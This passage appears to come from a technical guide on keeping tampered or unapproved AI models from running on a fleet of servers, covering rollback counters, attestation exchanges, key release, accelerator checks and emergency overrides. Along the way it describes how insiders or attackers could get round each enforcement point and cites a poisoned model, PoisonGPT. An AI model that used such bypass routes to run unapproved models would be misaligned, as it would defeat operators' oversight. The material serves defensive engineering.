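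Android Verified Boot applies this rule to operating systems. Each release has a signed rollback index, and the phone refuses any release whose index is below the stored one. Android's *Device Integrity* requires manufacturers to keep the stored index where the phone's startup program can detect tampering. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes one option, the replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a reserved area of a flash storage chip. Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* adds that a counter must keep its value when power is lost and stop at its maximum instead of returning to zero.

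Android can wait to raise the stored index until the new release has started successfully, so that the phone can return to the old release if the update fails. If a registry waited in the same way, the withdrawn model would remain usable in the meantime. The operator should test a new edition on a few servers first, then have every other server raise its counter as soon as it accepts the edition.

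Hardware counters are slow and wear out, which makes them awkward for databases but hardly matters for a registry. Hartono and colleagues give these figures:

| Counter | Time to raise it | Lifetime limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, an earlier TEE | 80 to 250 ms | 1.05 million increments |
| TPM | About 25 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million |
| RPMB in flash storage | About 20 ms | 4.3 billion |
| ROTE, with four servers | 1 to 3 ms | None |

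Even if the authority issued a new edition every hour, a TPM good for 300,000 increments would last 34 years.

*ROTE* needs no counter hardware, because a group of machines keep counters for one another. To roll one machine back, an attacker has to reset every machine in the group to its initial state. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) considers this less robust than a hardware counter, since the group keeps its counters in memory. A single rack could run such a group, but machines that share a power supply may all restart together, so spreading the group over several racks would be safer.

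A crash can look like an attack if it happens between saving the new state and raising the counter. The CRISP software saves the state first, so a crash at that point leaves different numbers and the program won't start again. Raising the counter first has the same problem, according to *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017), because the saved number is then too low. With signed editions, the server can avoid this by saving the new edition first. If it crashes before raising the counter, the edition's number is higher than the counter's, which the rule allows. This is safe because only the authority can issue a higher number. If the server numbered the list itself, a crash could lead to two different lists with the same number. The authority should therefore issue a new numbered edition when it answers a query about an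 unknown model, so the server never has to number its own additions.

A new or repaired server whose counter starts at zero will accept every old edition, so before it runs any model, it should get the current edition number from the authority and set its counter to match. The same applies after a reset. Android returns its stored indexes to zero when an owner unlocks a phone, but it requires the owner's physical presence and erases the owner's data. Resetting a server's counter should likewise erase its registry.

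### Devices without a network

Engineers have to fill the registry in advance for a device that never connects to the authority, such as one on a ship. On a connected computer, they verify each model's signature, compute its identifier and obtain a signed registry for the device. They then carry the models and the registry to the device, which checks the registry's signature and edition number before using it.

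The device must already hold the authority's public key. Thistle's software reads the key from its configuration, so anyone who could edit that configuration could substitute their own key. Android requires protected storage for such keys.

Filling the registry from whatever is on the device's disk is easier but unsafe, because if somebody has already altered a model, the device will accept the altered version from then on. IMA has a similar set-up mode, called fix, which stores the current hash of each file as the correct one.

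A disconnected device receives no notice that the authority has withdrawn a model, or that someone has stolen the authority's key, until its next update. If engineers visit every 90 days, a withdrawn model may keep running for almost 90 days. Expiry dates can shorten that period, but dates set too early would stop a working device between visits.

Expiry also depends on the clock, which an administrator may be able to set back. Hartono and colleagues assume a trusted source of time and suggest protected programs that get the time from a remote server and then keep track of it locally. A device without a network can at least reject any time earlier than the date on its newest registry or the latest time in its protected records. This prevents someone from setting the clock back a long way, but not from repeatedly stopping it.

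Alternatively, an entry could be valid for a limited number of loads, such as 1,000. The device would increment a hardware counter at each load. Incrementing the counter in a TPM would add about 25 milliseconds to a load that takes many seconds.

### Testing the registry

Each test should start with a genuine, approved model, to confirm that the server runs it. Otherwise a server that refuses everything would pass.

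To test whether the server rejects forged entries, the operator changes one byte of a model's tokenizer and adds an entry for the new identifier. The server should reject the entry if it is unsigned, signed with another key, or copied from a genuine entry with only the identifier replaced. The operator should also try a genuine entry for another class of device, and one whose expiry date has been changed to a later one.

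Testing for rollback requires a copy of the whole disk. The operator saves the disk while the registry still lists a test model, withdraws the model, and waits for the server to accept the new edition. The operator then switches the server off, restores the saved disk, and starts the server again. The server should reject the old registry and refuse to run the test model. Restoring only the registry file isn't enough, because a badly built server that keeps its counter in another file on the same disk could pass. The operator should also cut the power while the server is installing a new edition. After restarting, the server should accept the new edition without treating the crash as an attack.

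For the clock test, the operator lets an entry expire, disconnects the network, sets the clock back to a date before the expiry and restarts the server. The server should still treat the entry as expired. The operator should repeat the test with the clock set forward and then corrected, because a server that stores the latest time its clock has shown may reject valid entries after one wrong reading.

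## Asking an outside authority about an unknown model

Suppose an engineer copies a sixth model, a newly quantised release, to one of the operator's 10,000 servers. The server hashes the files, finds no entry in its registry and waits for the attestation authority's decision before running the model. An attacker may control everything between the server and the authority, including the server's operating system, which carries the messages. The authority's reply must therefore be impossible to forge and valid only for this model and this request.

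### The exchange, message by message

If an authority answers queries from anyone, the exchange consists of only a query and a reply. If it also requires evidence about the server, the authority has to send a message first.

1. Challenge. The authority sends the server a random number.
2. Query. The server sends the model's identifier, the hashing method, the intended use and a random number of its own, the nonce. If the authority wants evidence, the server's hardware signs its current measurements together with the challenge and a digest of the query.
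3. Appraisal. The authority compares the evidence with reference values, looks up the identifier in its records and applies its policy.
4. Verdict. The authority returns a signed approval or refusal. A refusal should include the reason, because "no record" calls for a review and "withdrawn" calls for an investigation.
5. Check. The server checks the signature with the authority's public key, which it already holds, then the nonce, the identifier, the use and the expiry date.
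6. Entry. If everything matches, the server installs the new registry edition that came with the reply and raises its counter.

| Field | Attack it prevents |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, in the reply | Someone presents the approval of one model as the answer about another |
| Server's nonce, in the query and the reply | Someone replays an approval recorded before the authority withdrew it |
| Authority's challenge, in the evidence | A server sends evidence from before someone altered its software |
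| Digest of the query, in the evidence | An altered server attaches a healthy server's evidence to its own query |

The use, device class, expiry date and signature protect the reply in the same way as they protect a registry entry.

The server should compare the identifier in the reply with the value its protected software measured. If it compares the reply only with the query, the operating system can replace the sixth model's identifier with an approved model's before sending the query. The server would then receive a genuine approval, but for different files from the ones it is about to load.

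The authority puts the nonce in its reply but not in the registry entry, because the server must be able to use the entry again at next month's restart. If the entry names a class of device, the other 9,999 servers in that class must be able to use it too. The authority therefore signs the entry separately, then signs a reply that contains the nonce and the new registry edition.

To guard against replay, Sharif recommends that customers who receive signed answers from a model accept a signature only if its timestamp is within 300 seconds of the present and its nonce is new. This requires an accurate clock and a list of recent nonces, whereas a server that chose the nonce itself needs to store only that one number.

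Evidence about the server isn't always worth collecting. The answer to whether a publisher released a particular file is the same for every server, and a server with altered software can run the model despite a refusal. Evidence matters more when the authority holds something the server needs, such as the key to encrypted weights. NVIDIA documents a set-up of this kind, in which a verifier releases a secret only if the evidence passes its evaluation.

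### What NVIDIA's service vouches for

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) already does much the same for hardware. NVIDIA opened it for general use in July 2023, with support for the H100. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA describe its steps. NRAS receives a signed report from a GPU and fetches reference values from a separate store, the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service. It uses another NVIDIA service to validate the signatures on both, compares the report with the reference values and returns a signed token. NVIDIA runs NRAS inside an attested TEE.

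According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the token contains the nonce, the issuer and an overall true-or-false result. More detailed claims cover each device, including checks on the reference manifests for the GPU's driver and its VBIOS, the firmware that starts the chip. NVIDIA says its attestation services verify "your NVIDIA hardware and software", which does not include a language model from another publisher.

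*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the GPU's token doesn't cover the model. The system combines the H100 with Intel's TDX to produce signed statements about language models. It uses the token to verify the GPU's driver, firmware and configuration, but has to compute digests of the model and its tokenizer separately and include them in the statement that Intel's hardware signs. A server could therefore obtain a favourable result from NRAS and then load PoisonGPT.

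On the marketing page that limits the service to NVIDIA hardware and software, NVIDIA also promises confirmation that "systems are authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", which a buyer could easily take to include the model. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the cloud service over other ways of checking a GPU, but that service doesn't check the model's weights. Before relying on any such product, the operator should ask which signed field contains the model's digest and who supplied the reference value for it.

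A GPU's token also doesn't cover the processor that controls the GPU. Intel calls GPU-only attestation incomplete and prefers a combined check. Its service, Intel Trust Authority, verifies the processor's evidence, passes the GPU's evidence to NRAS and returns a single token with both results. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. Software inside the TEE still has to supply a model measurement for the combined token.

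### Token formats and draft standards

NRAS returns its results as Entity Attestation Tokens (EATs), a format that the IETF standardised in RFC 9711. An EAT is a signed list of claims, each with a label and a value. Servers usually write it as JSON, a text format, while small devices can use CBOR, a more compact binary format. The standard defines common claims, such as the nonce, and lets anyone add others. A token can therefore follow RFC 9711 without containing a model's digest.

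For a server with several GPUs, NVIDIA returns one overall token and a separate token for each device. The overall token contains a digest of each device's claims. If someone replaces the claims for a faulty GPU with those for a healthy one, the digest no longer matches.

Several Internet-Drafts propose extensions. Anyone can submit these documents to the IETF, and they last at most six months without renewal. No IETF working group has adopted the drafts described here. Sharif's draft comes closest to model authentication. Besides the quantisation records described earlier, it defines a deployment record that ties the digest of the deployed weights to a hardware attestation and to a key for signing the model's answers. The draft has since reached its expiry date.

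*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft that expires in January 2027, defines a format for the combined attestation results of TDX and NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) classes it among mechanisms that establish the state of the platform.

Das also discusses a proposal to issue a signed receipt for each answer a model gives. The receipt contains the model's identity, digests of the input and output, and a running number that reveals missing receipts. Das points out that a missing receipt doesn't stop the answer from reaching the customer. Receipts can therefore help investigators identify which model answered, but the server still has to check the model before running it.

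Das's draft, which expires in March 2027, describes how to control the release of sensitive information from inside a model, such as its detailed output probabilities, but not how to verify the model's files. An operator building a query service today can use RFC 9711 for the token, but will have to agree with the authority on a claim to carry the model's identifier.

### Separate tokens for the device and the model

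*Secure TinyML on Edge Devices* (2024), a preprint about machine learning on very small computers, proposes two tokens: one about the device, signed with the chip maker's key, and one about the model, signed with a key belonging to the device's maker or another party. The model token includes the verifier's challenge and a digest of the device token, so nobody can pair a model token from one device with a device token from another. Its other claims include the model's name, version, publisher, digest and accuracy.

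The researchers built the system on a microcontroller with 2 MB of storage, using small models that detect unusual machine noises. In the simplest case, the device took 27.8 milliseconds to produce both tokens, which totalled 1,084 bytes. Describing every layer in the largest model increased the model token from 537 bytes to 4,218 bytes with numbered labels, or 9,468 bytes with text labels. Producing both tokens could then take up to six times as long as running the model once.

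The 27.8 milliseconds doesn't include the time to hash the model, because the device used a digest stored during set-up. That digest identifies the model that engineers installed, so the device has to hash the model again to detect a later change. The accuracy claim is also weaker than it looks, because the device doesn't test the accuracy. The device's maker writes most of the model token in advance, and the device adds the model's digest and the signature.

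The device answers a request about its model only if the other party proves it already knows the model's digest. This keeps strangers from learning what the device runs. It also makes the scheme suitable for an authority that wants to confirm an expected model, but not for one that has to identify an unknown model.

The two tokens for the operator's servers could come from the TEE and the GPU, as in Chantasantitam and colleagues' system. In that system, the signed statement covers the requester's challenge, the requested operation, the digests of its inputs and outputs, and the GPU's token if the operation uses a GPU. The requester passes the statement to a verifier, which gets reference values for the model from a trusted authority because it usually can't recompute them.

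### What a verdict can assert

A reply of "approved" could mean, for example, that the authority has only seen the files before, or that it has tested the model thoroughly.

| Verdict | What the authority needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| These bytes are known | An earlier record of the identifier | Who made the model, and whether anyone examined it |
| This publisher released them | The publisher's signature and expected identity | Whether the model is safe or works properly |
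| A regulator cleared this version | The regulator's signed decision | Whether other versions or uses are acceptable |
| An evaluation gave this result | A signed record that ties the result to the model and the test | Anything the test doesn't measure |

PoisonGPT would pass a check for known models once somebody catalogued it, and its copy under Mithril Security's name would pass as a genuine release from that company. The verdict should therefore state the exact claim and who made it, so that the operator can require a combination, such as a release by IBM and a minimum score on a safety test.

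A regulator's clearance should list the identifiers it covers, because correcting a chat template produces a new identifier and may require a new decision. Asokan argues in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that checks by an official body may not be enough, because the body may be unable to see confidential training data, such as health records, and customers may need an answer before the review finishes. Asokan and his colleagues propose having the hardware sign the result of a test, so that others can verify it without seeing the data.

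Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, developed this for small models. They used Intel SGX, which protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. To measure accuracy, the protected program reads the model M and the test set D into protected memory once, hashing both on the way, which leaves no gap between check and use. It runs the test, calculates the accuracy A and has the hardware sign

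Sign(H(M), H(D), A),

along with a measurement of the program itself.

The verifier checks the hardware's signature and looks up the program's measurement in a list of the properties that each program is certified to attest. A program certified to test accuracy, for example, can't attest how the model was trained. A trusted party must also certify the digest of the test set, or the model's owner could write an easy test and attest a perfect score.

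Duddu and colleagues tried this on six models that classified census records, faces or film reviews. Measuring and signing an accuracy result added at most 0.35% to the computing time. That was for the shortest test, where it added 34 milliseconds to 9.7 seconds. It added about 0.002% to the longest test, which took nearly two hours. Attesting a model's training added at most 0.32%.

Attesting a single answer cost far more, adding between 40% and 3,955%. The smallest model needed less than a millisecond to answer, while the hardware took about 29 milliseconds to sign. Signing with a software key that the hardware had attested once reduced the added time to between 17% and 117%. (The paper prints these figures as 0.17% and 1.17%, but its own timings show that they are ratios, not percentages.)

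The largest of these models was 59 MB, about 1/2,400 the size of the operator's. Chantasantitam and colleagues later attested results for language models of up to 15 GB. For the knowledge test MMLU on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attestation took 2.5% of the total time when the questions fitted in protected memory and 11.2% when they stayed on disk, because the software then had to hash each question as it read it. The paper's summary gives less than 11% for common operations, but that 11.2% and the 11.4% for a chat session of 50 prompts are both slightly higher.

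An attested score shows that the named program ran and produced that number. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attestation can't show whether a method was implemented correctly. The model's owner could also have trained it on the test questions, or tested ten versions and submitted only the best score. An authority that approves models based on their scores should therefore choose the test and keep some of the questions secret until the model's identifier is fixed.

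### When no valid answer arrives

If servers run unknown models whenever they can't reach the authority, an attacker who can't forge an approval can get any model running by blocking the network. A server should therefore refuse to run a model that has no entry in its registry until the authority approves it. This causes little disruption in normal use. If the registry holds five approved models, they continue to load during an outage, and only a sixth, unknown model has to wait. An outage becomes more serious when existing approvals expire, so servers should request renewals well before then.

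A device can fail closed and still have a model to run. If a ship's navigation system can't get an answer about an update, it can keep running the previous version while that version's approval is valid. The operator could also let engineers run an unknown model on a test server that has no customer data and no access to other machines. Any emergency override for production servers should require a signed decision, with a short expiry date, from someone other than the local administrator.

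The server should treat a missing reply differently from an invalid one. A missing reply may only mean that the network is slow, so the server can try again with a new nonce. An invalid signature or the wrong identifier may indicate tampering, so the server should refuse the model and raise an alarm. If the server treated both cases as network errors, an attack would look like an ordinary fault.

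### Delay, and an authority inside the network

Producing the evidence takes longer than sending the query. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, the processor and the GPU took 0.7 to 1.6 seconds in total to produce it, which would add less than 5% to the 36-second checked load of a 140 GB model. If the server already has the root of the model's hash tree, it can send the query before it reads any weights. If nobody has reviewed the model, a review may take days, so the authority should report at once that it has no record rather than have the server keep a connection open until the review is done.

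Many simultaneous queries could cause a longer delay. If all 10,000 servers received the sixth model at once and the authority spent one second on each query in turn, the last server would wait nearly 2 hours and 47 minutes. The operator can avoid this by distributing the new registry edition before the model, so that the servers find an entry at the first lookup and send no query.

An authority inside the operator's own network can answer faster and keep working when the internet connection fails. It may still depend on an outside service to check part of the evidence. NVIDIA gives instructions for running Trustee, a program that checks evidence and releases secrets, in a trusted environment that the customer sets up. In NVIDIA's configuration, Trustee sends the GPU's evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). If the connection to NRAS failed, the internal authority could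 look up a model but couldn't complete a fresh check of the GPU.

The operator could also keep the authority outside and run only a relay inside. The relay fetches each signed registry edition once and passes it to all the servers. It doesn't need the authority's private key, so someone who takes over the relay can't create approvals. They can only withhold new editions or send old ones, and the servers use their counters to reject any edition older than the one they have.

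### What the authority learns from the queries

The authority learns from each query which model a server is about to run. Anyone can compute the digest of a public model, so hashing the name doesn't hide it. A series of queries can also reveal when the operator changes models and roughly how many servers it has. Attestation evidence also identifies the hardware. Under the terms for the research version of its attestation services, which customers may not use in production, NVIDIA collects the customer's IP address and information that identifies the GPU.

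The simplest way for a server to hide which model it is asking about is to download the authority's whole list and search it locally. At 200 bytes per entry, a list of two million models takes up 400 MB, about 0.3% of the size of one of the operator's models. A relay can download the list for the whole fleet, so the authority sees one address instead of 10,000.

A server that can't store the whole list can send the authority just the first 12 bits of the model's identifier. The authority returns every entry that begins with those bits, about 490 of the two million, in a reply of roughly 98 KB. The authority must sign the whole group together with the nonce and the 12 bits, because otherwise someone could remove an entry in transit and make an approved model look unknown.

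Neither method hides the hardware's identity if the authority also requires evidence. The operator can send the evidence separately, so the service checking the GPU doesn't receive the model's identifier. A private model's digest doesn't reveal its weights, but an authority that receives the same digest from two companies learns that both have the same model. The operator can avoid this by approving its private models through an internal authority and never sending their identifiers outside.

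## Making sure that a model that fails the check cannot run

Suppose the authority refuses the sixth model, the quantised release that an engineer copied to one of the 10,000 servers. The refusal is only a signed message, so the files are still on the server's disk. The server needs a mechanism that stops it from loading them and that the engineer can't switch off.

The operator can enforce the refusal at four points.

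| Point of enforcement | What it withholds | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Admission controller, which approves jobs for a cluster of servers | Permission to start the job | The cluster's administrators; anyone who can start a program directly on a server can also get round it |
| Program that loads the model | The step that puts the weights on the accelerator | Anyone who can edit or replace the program |
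| Key broker | The key that decrypts the weights | Whoever controls the broker or signs its policy |
| Accelerator | Execution | The chip's maker, or anyone else who can sign its firmware |

An insider with administrator access can bypass an admission controller or an ordinary loading program, so these mainly protect against mistakes and outside attackers. Key release protects better against insiders, and companies already offer it. Enforcement in the accelerator would be the hardest to bypass, but it exists mostly in patent filings and research papers.

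### Checks by the cluster and by the loading program

Kubernetes starts programs in groups called pods, and an admission controller checks each request for a new pod against the operator's rules before Kubernetes accepts it. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, wrote such rules for a cluster with no internet connection. A model's weights must come from the cluster's own store, and the request must identify them by digest, a hash of their contents, so nobody can substitute other files under an approved name. The weights also need the operator's signature and a signed bill of materials, a machine-readable description of the model. The cluster refused one validly signed model because its bill of materials listed the licence as GPL version 3, and the site allows only Apache 2.0 and MIT.

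These rules work only while the cluster's own software has not been compromised. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a confidential version of Kubernetes that treats the control plane, the software that assigns jobs to servers, as hostile. Someone with administrator access to a server can also start a program there without going through the cluster's software. Admission control is still worth having because it catches accidental mistakes before a server spends time reading 140 GB.

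A check in the loading program takes very little code. In Thistle's *MemryX Accelerator*, the developer passes the model file to a function called secure_load, which verifies the file's signature before the accelerator starts. The developer can skip the check just as easily by calling the start function directly. In Thistle's example, the start function receives the file's location on disk, so an attacker could replace the file after the signature check if secure_load doesn't supply a protected copy.

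*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a loader without this gap. The loader checks that the file names match the approved manifest exactly, then verifies the digest of each file in memory. It builds the weights from those same bytes without reopening the files. Reopening them by location would also be safe if their disk image stayed read-only.

Running the loader inside a TEE doesn't prevent an administrator from starting a different loader. A different loader produces a different attestation, so the operator has to withhold something the administrator needs, such as a decryption key, unless the attestation matches the original loader's.

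### Releasing the key only to approved software

The operator can store the weights in encrypted form and leave the key with a key broker, a service that releases it only to machines that present acceptable evidence. The confidential computing company OPAQUE published an open specification for this, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), in September 2026. It has not yet reached version 1.0. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the software that may decrypt them. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, sign the manifest.

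A launch goes through these steps.

1. Pin. In advance, the custodian stores the approved manifest's identity at the broker. Without this, a requester could bring its own manifest with valid signatures from its own keys.
2. Challenge. The serving software asks for the model's key, and the broker replies with a random number that works only once.
3. Evidence. The serving software creates a temporary key pair. The processor's attestation ties the challenge, the software's measurement and the new public key together. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
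4. Checks. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether the evidence is fresh, and whether anyone has revoked the credentials behind it. It also looks for the measurement in the manifest.
5. Sealed key. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key. Only the software with the matching private key can open it, so someone who forwards another machine's evidence receives a key they can't read.

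If any check fails, the broker sends no key. The 140 GB of encrypted weights can therefore sit on a disk that anyone can copy.

According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public version tests much less. Its introductory example runs the broker and the serving software in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in the public test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence. Passing them shows that the broker's logic works as written, but the operator still has to test the exchange on its own servers.

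Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, ran the public example for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The broker released the placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused to release it for a changed one, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". Siddique warns that an approved measurement doesn't make the software safe. If the approved program has a function that exports decrypted weights, attestation doesn't remove it.

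*Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, which follows a similar sequence. Each pod runs in its own small virtual machine inside a TEE. An agent in that machine sends evidence to a key broker outside, and the broker releases the model's key into protected memory. NVIDIA acknowledges that the operator of the servers can still refuse to run a model, and that the design does not fix flaws in the serving program.

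A separate virtual machine for each pod simplifies the broker's decision. Confidential AI instead protects a whole server as one unit, so two pods on the same server have the same launch measurement. With that measurement alone, any pod could have fetched another pod's key, so the company had to add a separate identity for each workload. A pod that runs a different program, or the same program with different start-up settings, can read the encrypted weights but doesn't get the key to decrypt them.

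WCM and NVIDIA also divide the responsibility differently. WCM requires two signatures on a policy that travels with the model's identity. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, which covers whole virtual machines, the model's provider writes the policy and stores it with the keys in an on-premises key management service. An insider who administers that service might be able to loosen the policy. Under WCM, an operator that builds its own models could be both builder and custodian, and two signatures from the same team would add little protection. Such an operator should give the keys to people who have no access to the servers.

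Commercial versions are recent. Corvex (2026) announced early availability of a key-release product in March, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, announced in October that customers' key managers can require attestation before releasing secrets. The approved software could still leak the weights, so Corvex overstates the protection when it calls it "a certainty".

Releasing keys through a broker brings back the dependence on another service that the local registry had removed. If the broker fails, a server that restarts can't decrypt even an approved model unless it has kept the key in sealed storage. The operator therefore needs several brokers that don't share a power supply or network connection, and also has to plan for the periodic renewals that WCM requires.

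### What an approved machine can still run

Key release prevents unapproved machines from running a protected model, but it doesn't stop an approved machine from running a different, unencrypted model. An administrator can download PoisonGPT to one of the 10,000 servers and start it with an ordinary loading program. Because PoisonGPT needs no key, the broker never receives a request that it could refuse or log.

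The approved software can refuse to load a model that fails the check. In Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*, for example, the protected machine rejects any volume of weights that doesn't match its commitment. But the administrator can run different software on the same hardware instead.

The operator can withhold other things that an unapproved model would need, such as the private key for the service's web certificate. If the broker releases this key only to approved software, PoisonGPT can run on the server but can't answer customers under the service's name. The operator can also set its load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, to use only servers with current attestations. These measures are enough for an operator that wants to protect its customers from wrong answers, but a regulator that wanted to prevent a model from running at all would need a check in the accelerator.

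An altered model can still decrypt without an error, because some common forms of disk encryption don't detect changes to the data and decrypt it to different weights. The server should therefore also compare the decrypted model's digest with the one in the registry. WCM can optionally link to OpenSSF Model Signing, so that the publisher's signature can cover the weights named in the manifest.

The accelerator could also do the decryption, as in Microsoft and Graphcore's ITX. *Securing Machine Learning Models During Edge Inference*, a technical disclosure from April 2026, proposes another chip that does this. If such a chip ran only encrypted models, whoever held the keys could decide which models it ran.

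### Pathtronic's design for an accelerator that refuses models

In July 2019, Pathtronic, a San Francisco company, applied for a patent on a chip with this kind of check. *Systems And Methods Of Security For Trusted Artificial Intelligence Hardware Processing* (Kumar Addepalli, Jyothi and Poojari, 2020) describes a hashing unit inside the accelerator's computing blocks. A control circuit directs the hashing unit as follows.

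1. The circuit fetches the expected digest and, for an encrypted model, the decryption key from a memory for security settings.
2. It sets up the hashing unit and feeds it the model, whole or in pieces.
3. It compares the result with the expected digest.
4. If they match, the chip decrypts the model if necessary and runs it. If they don't, it doesn't run the model.

In one version, the security modules work without an operating system, so an administrator couldn't disable them by replacing a program on the host. The chip hashes the model before decrypting it, so the expected digest in the registry apparently covers the encrypted copy, and encrypting the same weights with a new key would produce a new identifier.

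The check in the application is weak because the user supplies the expected digest along with the model. An administrator who can submit an altered model can also submit that model's digest, and the chip will find a match. The comparison then shows only that the model reached the chip intact. To enforce an approval, the chip would have to accept digests only from a party whose signature it can check.

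The application also describes a network of registered models, which could supply the digests. Members add models to a distributed database, which has a digest entry for each encrypted model. Access rules determine who may add or fetch models. For example, car makers could maintain a private network for self-driving vehicles. A policy engine on the device looks up on the network which user may run which model, and can store the result in protected memory. An arbitration authority verifies the exchanges between devices and the network and helps identify members who misbehave.

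This comes close to the sequence of identifier, local registry and outside authority, but none of the application's 18 claims covers keeping a local list of approved models and sending a query only when a model is missing from it. The arbitration authority oversees members and exchanges, whereas an attestation authority would decide whether a particular digest is acceptable.

### Other filings and chips on the market

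Several other filings cover parts of the sequence. In Intel's patent *Integrity Verification of Pre-Compiled Artificial Intelligence Model Blobs Using Model Signatures*, execution depends on the model's embedded identifier. In Intel's application *Methods and Apparatus to Verify the Integrity of a Model*, a TEE checks a security manifest before the machine stores the model in memory. *Hardware Accelerator and Method of Operating a Hardware Accelerator*, by Lehment and Michiels, places a watermark checker beside the circuits that run the model, much as Baidu's patent does. The Prosecution Insights record for patent application 17/131,462 describes a score that determines whether each model may run in a network of vehicles or other local devices.

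Judging by their abstracts and published claims, none of these filings combines a model identifier with a local registry and an authority for unlisted models. Someone may have filed a combination of all three under a less obvious title.

No accelerator on sale appears to carry out the whole sequence either. NVIDIA's H100 accepts only signed firmware when it starts, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but this check doesn't make it reject a language model whose digest is missing from a list.

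The closest product may be the Neural Engine, the AI accelerator in Apple's chips. *Security and isolation*, a chapter of an independent reverse-engineering guide, describes checks that Apple's driver makes before it passes a compiled model to the engine. The driver verifies a signature over the compiled program and compares the file on disk with the system's record of trusted files, which somewhat resembles a local registry. It also prevents one application from using a model that another has loaded. But the driver is part of the operating system, and the engine's firmware computes no hashes and checks only that the program has a valid structure. An attacker who controlled the driver could therefore send the engine an unapproved model.

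Researchers in AI governance have proposed chips that work only with a signed licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the idea with Secure Boot, which stops a personal computer from starting with unauthentic firmware. It also mentions a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock functions of a chip. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a licence that would name a model, a computing budget and a period of validity, and that the chip would enforce without a network connection. Such a licence would be much like a registry entry that the chip reads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that on-chip licensing still needs research before it could withstand determined attackers.

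The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets the more modest requirement that accelerators verify the signature on all code, including the small programs that perform a model's individual operations, before running it. This would block tampered compiled code but not altered weights.

An accelerator that checks each block of weights before using it needs room to store the block and may sit idle while it waits. *SILK* (2026) describes an accelerator that starts calculating while the data arrives and withholds its output until the whole stream has passed the check. An altered model could run briefly, but the accelerator would not release its results. SILK hides its check values in the lowest bits of the quantised weights, which slightly alters some of them, so the operator would have to compute the model's identifier after adding the check values.

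### An emergency override and its record

Sooner or later the check will block a model that the operator urgently needs. For example, an approved model might start giving dangerous answers at night, when engineers have a corrected version but the review team is asleep. If the only way to run the corrected version is to switch off checking, somebody will switch it off on all 10,000 servers and may forget to switch it back on.

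An override should be a registry entry for one identifier that expires after a few hours and leaves every other check in force. Two people other than the administrator who requested it should approve it. If the emergency affects 50 servers, the entry should name those 50.

The record of an override should include:

- the model's identifier and the servers that may run it
- who asked for the override, who approved it and why
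- when it began and when it expires
- which checks the model had not passed
- every load that relied on it

The operator should send this record to a system that the servers' administrators can't edit, and each override should raise an alarm. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for an audit trail of attestations and key releases that contains no prompts, responses, weights or keys, and it makes sense to leave these out of this record too. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports advice from Microsoft and NVIDIA to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. The operator should also record each override as an open risk, and close the entry only when somebody has completed the missing checks.

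Key release makes overrides harder to arrange. Under WCM, if an emergency fix changes the serving software, the builder and the custodian must both sign a revised manifest before the broker will release a key. The operator should find out in advance who can sign outside working hours, and can also keep a tested fallback version of the serving software on the approved list.

### When a legitimate update looks like an attack

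Most refusals will probably come from ordinary updates that somebody forgot to register. Correcting a chat template changes the model's identifier. A security fix changes the serving software's measurement, and new firmware changes the evidence from the processor or GPU. If all 10,000 servers restarted with a new software image before the broker's manifest listed it, none would receive a key.

The operator can avoid this by approving an update before installing it. It adds the new measurement to the manifest beside the old one, gets the signatures and gives the revised manifest to the broker. It then updates 100 servers, 1% of the fleet, and confirms that they load all five models before updating the rest. The old measurement should stay in the manifest until every server has been updated and the operator no longer needs the option of returning to the old version. If the update fixes a security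 flaw, that period should be short.

The log should show which check failed and the expected and actual values. If many servers report the same unexpected digest just after a release, somebody probably forgot to register it. Engineers should still compare the digest with the signed release, because tampering with a copy in shared storage would produce the same pattern. An unexpected digest on only one server suggests a damaged disk or a local change. The server should not adopt the new value automatically in either case.

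### Changing one byte

The basic test is to change one byte of an approved model and confirm that the model doesn't start. Changing a byte in a file's header may crash the loading program, and the test would then appear to succeed even with the check switched off. Flipping the lowest bit of one weight in the middle of a file is better, because the altered model should run normally if nothing stops it.

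The operator first starts the genuine model with the check on. It then makes the altered copy and runs it with the check off, on an isolated server without customer data, to confirm that the copy works. When the check is turned back on, the altered copy must fail, and the log must record a digest mismatch as the reason. Finally, the operator restores the original bit and confirms that the model starts.

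With a system such as Modelwrap, the serving program may start and then fail when it reaches the altered block. The test should therefore confirm that the server never answers a request, not just that an error appears in the log.

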